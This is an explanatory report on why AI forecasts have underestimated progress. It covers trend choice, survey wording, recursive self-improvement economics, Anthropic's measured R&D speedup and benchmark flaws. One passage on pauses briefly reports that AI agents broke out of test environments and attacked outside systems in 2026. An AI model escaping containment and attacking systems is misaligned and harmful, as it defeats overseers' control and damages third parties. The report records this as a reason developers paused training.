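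### Choosing which trend to extend

In early 2025, forecasters could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the faster trend and the older one, and AI progress continued on the faster one.

A forecaster who fits a line to the whole record of time horizons gets a longer doubling time than one who fits only recent AI systems, and the difference compounds quickly. The table compares three doubling times. Its last column starts from 1.5 hours, the longest 80% horizon when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026.

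| Doubling time | Growth over 18 months | Horizon at the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | About 6 times | 3.5 hours |
| 4 months | About 23 times | 6.4 hours |
| 89 days | About 70 times | 10.9 hours |

The panel's median forecasts match the slowest rate. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. Todd's forecast of 6 hours implies a little over four months. Panel members may have reached their numbers another way, since someone who splits her probability between fast growth and a stall can have the same median. Still, this explanation is better supported than the straight-line mistake because it fits the published medians of a whole panel.

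Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index show the change of speed. The record rose 6.5 points in 14 months, from 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 132.3 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024. It rose almost 18 points over about the next 14 months, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. It warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, and even GPT-4's score has an error range of 18 points, so the older pace is much less certain than the newer one.

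Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. If the doubling time had been 207 days, a 40% speedup would cut it to 148 days and raise growth over 18 months from about sixfold to about thirteenfold.

The faster pace roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way.

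A break in a trend is easy to find in hindsight, so researchers at Epoch AI tested how well different curves predicted scores that had not been used to fit them (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). For each of four measures of capability, they fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a cutoff date, checked the predictions for the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. For the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not settle on a precise growth rate.

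The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives an AI system only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. A single straight line predicted this measure best, with no sign of acceleration. The researchers suggest that this is because AI companies have not trained their models for such conditions. However, the researchers had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

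The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. In both subjects a computer can check answers automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. Forecasters underestimated progress mostly in the same two subjects, as one would expect if they had extended the older trend. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, casts doubt on the measured speed. It argues that modelling assumptions determine what counts as an equal step on the index, much as they do for IQ, and that the choice of benchmarks depends on the AI models of the day. If so, some of the measured acceleration may come from the choice of tasks.

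In early 2025, it was reasonable to expect a return to the older trend. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored ten points above the best model of the previous May, but no model beat that score for about the next three months. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored slightly lower than o1. These scores were as consistent with a single jump followed by the old pace as with a lasting change of pace. A forecast between the two was sensible, and one low result does not show otherwise. By April 2026, forecasters had seen another year of fast progress, so the panel's slow forecasts are harder to defend.

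### Old information

Forecasters sometimes start from outdated facts. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel what share of American work hours generative AI would assist, and gave them a starting figure of 2%. A later version of the source paper revised this to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Most panel members expected about 4% by the end of 2025, but the result was 5.7%. If they started from the 2% figure, they expected use to double. Doubling the revised midpoint would have given about 8%, which is too high. The forecast may therefore have been low only because the starting figure was wrong, and the panel may have overestimated growth.

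Good data can also go out of date while a survey is running. METR's result for Mythos doubled the record time horizon three days before the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey closed. Anyone who answered in April did so when the record was half as long.

The choice of respondents can have a similar effect. AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at leading conferences, but frontier AI companies now publish less there. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably under-represents those companies' researchers, who see new AI systems first.

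Slow publication is a different problem, because it misleads readers without making the forecast any worse. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The survey's date for HLMI was 2042, five years earlier than in the October 2023 survey. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey. Their readers had no way to know that a newer survey, conducted more than a year before, had produced an earlier date.

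*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* appeared in a journal two years after the October 2023 survey it reports. When the respondents answered, the best available model was GPT-4, which scored 125.8 on the Capabilities Index. By the month of publication, the highest score was 150.3. At the pace of the years before April 2024, that gain would have taken about three years.

Publication delay helps explain why academic opinion looks further behind than it is, but it doesn't explain the misses on FrontierMath or the olympiad, where the forecasters were wrong when they answered.

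### Reliance on historical base rates

Skilled forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar things have happened before. A base rate from a period when only people worked on a problem is a poor guide once machines can work on it too. For example, a forecaster estimating whether AI will solve a major open problem in mathematics might start with the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians solved one of them in the 25 years to the end of 2024. At that rate, the chance that anybody solves another within two years is about 8%, and the chance that AI does it must be lower.

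It is much less clear how many forecasters made this mistake. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, close to what the base rate suggests, but for different reasons. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* gives one explicit example of such reasoning. The blogger defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives 2034 as the middle date for its arrival, with a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045. Part of that 25% is meant to leave room for the "outside view", the practice of judging a case by the record of similar ones. Another part, the blogger admits, comes from over-applying the rule that nothing ever happens.

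Of all the explanations for low AI forecasts, reliance on base rates has the least evidence behind it. Superforecasters are known for using base rates, but their record is ambiguous. In 2022 they gave lower probabilities than the experts did to what AI later achieved. By spring 2026, however, they expected an eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than the experts did. They may have stopped trusting base rates on AI, or base rates may never have been the reason their forecasts were low. Base rates are also useful in other fields. In the 2022 tournament, the cautious forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture were closer to the truth.

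### Question wording

Wording has little effect on forecasts of a benchmark score, which leaves little to interpret, but it has a large effect on forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. One question asks when machines will be able to do every task, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The other asks about full automation of labour, when it will be possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be nearly the same. In every survey, they have been more than 50 years apart.

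Each date below is the year when the respondents' combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

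*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the questions about HLMI and full automation both told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". That wording does not fit Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that full automation comes later because it requires deployment. The paper says the cause of the gap between the two forecasts is unknown, but it points to two differences in how the questions were asked. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before respondents dated full automation, they dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may well lead people to give a later date.

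A smaller change in wording also moved the HLMI date by 17 years. In 2023, half the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts combined the two groups to get 2047. A third method was to ask researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years for a given area.

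The date also depends on how the analysts combine the answers. They fit a curve to each person's three numbers and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. In the 2016 survey, for example, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years, or 2116 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017), but the combined forecast reached 50% in 2136.

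People quoting the expert panel's date for AGI can easily leave out its conditions. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree. Assuming that it would, experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

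Without that assumption, the date would be later. If there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and half of that probability falls by 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, although combining medians this way is only approximate.

The panel's AGI is in most respects an easier target than HLMI, because it excludes physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. Yet the panel's date is eight years after the AI Impacts date of 2042, and the panel answered more than a year after the AI Impacts group. The two forecasts also differ in who answered, how the organisers combined the answers, and whether the question required other experts to agree, so readers can't tell from the two dates which group expects faster progress.

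Wording can also make forecasts too high. In 2025 the panel chose between scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues summarise the slow scenario as a plateau close to present capabilities. But in the full description, AI can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic objected that no option fit respondents who expected less than this, and that calling such a scenario "slow" might make fast progress seem normal. A study author replied that respondents had to pick the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower.

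Another criticism was that the institute reported the average answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress, when the question had asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario in 2030. A forecaster would answer 30% whether they were certain that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario or thought that share was only slightly more likely than not, so the answer doesn't give the scenario's probability. In response, the institute later reworded the result to match the question.

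### The revision test

People can test forecasts for bias before the event happens by looking at how forecasters revise them. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 30% chance by 2040, and expects news next year that will either raise her estimate to 50% or lower it to 20%. For 30% to be right today, the bad news must be twice as likely as the good. If she thought the two equally likely, her average estimate next year would be 35%, so that should already be her estimate. An unbiased forecast can therefore change a lot, but the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, should average to zero.

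Strictly, the rule applies only to the probability that an event happens by a fixed year. A median date should move slightly later with each year the event doesn't happen, because some of the earliest possible dates have been ruled out.

Each survey has given an earlier HLMI date than the last. The 2016 survey gave 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first reported the 2022 survey's date as 2059, while the journal article gives 2060. Later surveys gave 2047 and then 2042. Portfolio points out that the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Of that 27-year drop, eight years are due to the passing of time and 19 to earlier forecast dates.

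Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for general AI also moved earlier, from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, even for questions that require robotics. They add that individual forecasters sometimes move their dates later.

Other answers from the same AI Impacts surveys moved later. The forecast date for full automation of labour moved from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey, before moving earlier again. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also compares forecasts for 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016. By the later surveys, 15 of those dates had moved later and only three had moved earlier.

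The panel's recent revisions are nearly balanced. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-level scale. Of these people, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

The case for bias therefore rests mainly on the HLMI dates, which moved 19 years earlier. Thirteen of those years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. Unbiased forecasters also make one large revision after one large surprise, so that shift is weak evidence of bias. The further five-year shift by December 2024 is stronger evidence, because it suggests that researchers had not fully adjusted the first time. If they are still adjusting too slowly, the next survey should give a date earlier than 2042, and a researcher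 who expects that already has a reason to move her own forecast earlier.

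## Whether AI systems doing AI research will speed progress further

A forecast that extends the right trend can still underestimate progress, because AI systems now help build their successors. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI sooner, the trend will steepen. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued for an extreme version of this idea, in which a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow.

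People now call the process recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for anything from AI that helps a programmer to AI that builds its successor unaided. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

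### A model of the feedback

Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms. If *A* doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given capability. Let *R* stand for research effort. An equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 gives the speed at which *A* improves:

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *λ* sets how much extra research effort helps, and *β* sets how much harder new ideas become to find as *A* rises. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

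*g* = *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If research effort stays fixed and *β* is positive, growth slows as *A* rises. To keep growth steady, *λ* times the growth rate of *R* must equal *β* times the growth rate of *A*. The returns parameter, *r* = *λ*/*β*, is therefore the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1% increase in research effort.

Now suppose AI does some of the research, so that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises research effort by *φ*%. Then *R* = *A*^*φ*, and the growth rate becomes:

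*g* = *A*^(*λφ* − *β*)

Growth speeds up if the exponent is positive, which requires *λφ* to exceed *β*. Dividing by *β* gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

*r* × *φ* > 1

If the product is below 1, growth fades unless people keep adding researchers or computers. For example, if *λ* = *β* = 1, then *r* is 1, and by the time *A* has quadrupled, the growth rate has halved if *φ* = 0.5 or doubled if *φ* = 1.5.

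Good's conclusion needs more than a machine that can do research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the research effort AI adds. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that the evidence suggests that if AI automates AI research, the resulting feedback could overcome these diminishing returns.

### Bottlenecks in research

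The feedback *φ* may not stay constant. If 80% of research work becomes ten times faster and the other 20% doesn't change, a project that took 100 hours now takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speedup could not exceed five times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

As Anthropic's model Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this does not mean that research went eight times faster. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa considered engineers who used to spend half their time on work other than coding. If every piece of code still needs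 that other work, faster coding can at most double their output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now do less other work for each line of code, or that much of the extra code is less useful.

The computing power available for experiments may limit AI research more than the number of researchers does. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If each new idea needs a large experiment, a million AI systems doing research would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists have tried to measure how far clever researchers can make up for fewer experiments, but the results are inconclusive.

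AI may also speed up only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. Progress would then be a "growth spurt" that ends when AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding.

### What the developers report

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In his critique *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, futurist and novelist Ramez Naam points out that Anthropic's chart also shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks but completing none with full autonomy.

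Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the Mythos Preview model made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Company tests generally find that models beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but the same models often fail at complex debugging.

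METR tested whether AI could improve training code that people had already heavily optimised. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models a late version of the code and up to $10,000 each. The models made only small contributions. METR estimated that people had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% of extra speed, mostly on ideas that failed. A good score on training code that has not yet been optimised may therefore be weak evidence of how long the gains would continue.

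OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam compares this claim with OpenAI's own records of research tasks from January to July. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. He puts their 80% time horizon on this work at about 15 minutes, compared with an estimated four hours on benchmarks, and finds no clear improvement by July.

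Naam admits that the tasks differ, so the sixteenfold gap partly reflects what OpenAI's researchers choose to delegate. His data also stop just before usage surged. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart in the same OpenAI report that shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from about $150 in early July to $600 in late August. More importantly, AI can speed up research without working alone, since an assistant that needs a correction every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a day.

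### A faster pace at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, after its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI had caused most of it, perhaps 80%.

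Anthropic has stopped just short of claiming a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites Anthropic's estimate of a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and of about 1.7 times in a later document. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's interval is too wide to distinguish a pace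 of 1.7 from a pace of 2.

The estimate depends on models that Anthropic has not released, including three that it finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise the old pace. Outsiders can't check the internal results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

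If the estimate is right, informed people have again expected too little. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

The staff's estimates are much higher than the measured change. In informal polls and interviews, people who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If about half the research work became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, Amdahl's law implies that the whole would be about 1.9 times faster. But the staff may have overestimated their gains. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May 2026 and found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing, and people's poor ability to answer such questions.

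### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace does not show that AI progress can now accelerate on its own, because the companies have also been adding staff, chips and AI agents. OpenAI reported in July that internal coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months. Such a burst of effort temporarily raises the growth rate even if *r* × *φ* is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated the product. They split *φ* into two steps: better algorithms produce a more capable model, and a more capable model raises research effort. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so *r* is 1. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. To sustain the loop, those seven points must triple research effort. Cunningham and colleagues round this threshold to 15% more effort per point.

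They then estimate how much each point has actually added to researchers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI had made researchers four times as productive over that range, as Anthropic's staff estimated for Mythos Preview, each point would have added about 9%. At that rate, seven points would raise research effort by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 3. The authors think even the fourfold figure is too high, so they conclude that the loop did not yet sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

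The conclusion is sensitive to *r*. The paper lists one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. However, tenfold improvement fits poorly with the rest of the model. Combined with four- or fivefold annual growth in training compute, it implies a gain of about 25 points a year on the index, whereas the record has risen by about 15. Threefold improvement implies about 17. In a July note about the paper, two METR researchers who co-wrote it call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

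Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a shortfall that large would mean AI had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points, instead of by four. That is near the low end of the gains that technical workers reported in METR's survey, which ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much AI helps researchers, which controlled experiments inside the companies could measure.

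The newest staff reports suggest a stronger loop. The twelvefold gain is twice what Anthropic's staff reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model. If research effort had also doubled, the increase would meet the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored at most about 4.5 points higher. But research effort may not double when researchers' productivity does, because much of the effort goes into experiments.

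People also disagree about whether the gains will run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves those on the high branches to people. Noahpinion cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each step of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. Dwarkesh Patel replies that mathematics looked similar until recently. He thinks AI research also offers many easy gains to a system that never stops trying.

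Even a self-sustaining loop might produce only narrow progress. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, than across the economy. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI would lack practice at most kinds of work, because nobody has recorded the data it could learn from and automated researchers could not judge success at work they do not yet understand. Benchmark scores in mathematics and programming could then rise faster while other skills improved at the old pace.

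### Forecasts of acceleration

Many AI researchers take the stronger possibility seriously. In a 2025 survey, 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a paper on the subject, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to the Israeli news report *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'* ("Millions of digital researchers"), published by Srugim, they argue that one organisation could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and that within the next few years AI could fully automate projects that now take months. They want governments to require regular reports on research automation, place independent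 auditors inside companies, and limit how much AI may improve in a given period. Their argument concerns what could happen if AI reaches expert level, and it does not settle whether *r* × *φ* exceeds 1.

In an earlier pilot survey, published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

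The forecasters also gave estimates assuming AI had outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. Many forecasters already expected AI to beat people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, so they would have learned little from that result. The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the median expert gave more than an 18% chance and the median superforecaster less than 0.5%. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was small.

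Progress since then makes the 8% look low. The pilot's baseline was the older pace of about 8 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic's models had been improving by 15 points a year and now improve 1.9 times as fast, they gain about 28 points a year, more than three times the baseline. That pace would have to last two years to meet the pilot's definition, and Anthropic's index may not match Epoch AI's exactly.

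### Chips, power and pauses

As research is automated, progress depends less on human labour and more on computing power. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, but continued growth needs money, factories, electricity and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Some algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs, so a shortage of chips could also reduce the value of what AI researchers discover.

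Anthropic considers a stall unlikely. The Decoder reports that the company considers energy and chip shortages possible but has not seen progress flatten so far. METR also saw no evidence of bottlenecks big enough to stop further progress at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of specific bottlenecks, so readers have to take that finding largely on trust.

Developers also slowed their own work in 2026 after their AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

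Short pauses have little effect on a yearly trend. At twice the old pace, a complete two-week halt loses about four weeks of progress at the old rate, and METR's estimate for Anthropic already covers the months in which the company paused part of its training. To cancel out a doubled pace, a developer would have to stop for half of every year. A lasting slowdown would need rival companies to stop together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September, and the Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump opposed it. In a statement that Jack Clark reproduces, chief scientists and co-founders of leading AI companies ask the US government to support international work on the tools for such a slowdown. Forecasters who expect a coordinated pause are therefore also predicting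 a political agreement.

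## Why a high benchmark score does not mean the work can be handed over

Benchmarks contain errors that make AI look better or worse than it is. Even a sound benchmark differs from most jobs because the goal is clear, the AI system gets the information it needs, and mistakes do no harm.

### Flawed problems and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, consists of problems that programmers have already fixed in 12 public projects. An AI system gets a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes automatic tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious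 flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

Many of the flawed tests require something the description leaves out. One set of tests loads a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix with another name fails. Another description covers one bug, but its tests check fixes for three.

About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. A system that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, already close to that limit, so flawed problems may explain the AI Digest participants' overestimate as much as slow progress does.

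Leaked answers, by contrast, inflate scores. AI companies train their models on public code, which includes the original fixes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce an original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Google's model did this for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggests that it remembered details of the answers. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have a strategic reason to retire a benchmark that makes its rivals look good, but the problems are public, so others can check the flaws.

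OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so AI systems must have passed some of the broken ones, perhaps because weak tests accepted incomplete fixes. But broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise. Even if AI systems passed all of them, about 50 of the 80 points came from sound tasks, which is more than twice the original score. OpenAI also found fewer leaked answers than in the older benchmark.

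Mathematics benchmarks have errors as well. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The record of 40.7% from the end of 2025 predates the correction, so the difference between it and a score on the corrected version reflects both improvements in AI and repairs to the test.

### Changes in test software

An AI model takes a test through a program, often called a harness, that gives it the tasks, runs its commands and manages what it can remember. The model's score can depend heavily on the harness. In the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test, for example, AI must work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management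 features designed by OpenAI.

Both scores are real, and customers who use OpenAI's features may benefit from them. But only the 62.7% can be compared with other companies' scores on the standard software. Comparing an older model's standard score with the 99.9% would mistake 37 points of better software for progress in the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to its test software in February 2026, which creates a similar break in Epoch AI's own records.

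METR's time horizons changed less with new software than with new tasks. When METR (2026) reran its original tasks on new software, the 50% horizon of o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, but both changes were small compared with the error bars. When METR changed both the tasks and the software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though METR calculated the two figures from mostly the same AI models.

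### Too few long tasks

METR's set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). METR's analysis of the method also shows how much a few tasks can change the result. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on the full set, but only 7 hours and 11 minutes on the tasks that METR has kept private. Almost all of the difference comes from a handful of public machine learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

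METR's time horizons also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. If Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it actually did, METR's method would have given it a shorter 50% horizon, 9 hours instead of 12. METR fits a single curve to both easy and hard tasks, so occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The same failures reduce the 80% horizon, which would otherwise almost double to more than two hours.

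### The audit of forecasting evidence

Some forecasters link capability to a cause, such as the computing power used in training, so they can predict what happens if the cause changes. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined whether public data can support such forecasts. The single-author preprint covers 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Estimates of training compute exist for 43 and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven systems have both.

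Which data are missing depends largely on whether a model is open or closed. AI companies that keep their models closed mostly keep their training compute secret too, and none of the 35 downloadable systems in the sample has a METR time horizon. A forecast of how much a chip shortage would slow the growth of time horizons therefore rests on seven systems, unless the forecaster has private data.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the sample, or 73%, come from METR, so an error in METR's tasks or methods could affect all 52. Those results cover only 26 systems, because METR reports both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each system and derives both from the same curve. Counting each system once would give METR 26 of 45 results, or 58%. Costa chose the sample, so neither percentage describes all published AI evaluations.

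The preprint recommends that forecasters state which test, version and software their predicted dates depend on, and include the uncertainty from each. It does not conclude that forecasting is impossible.

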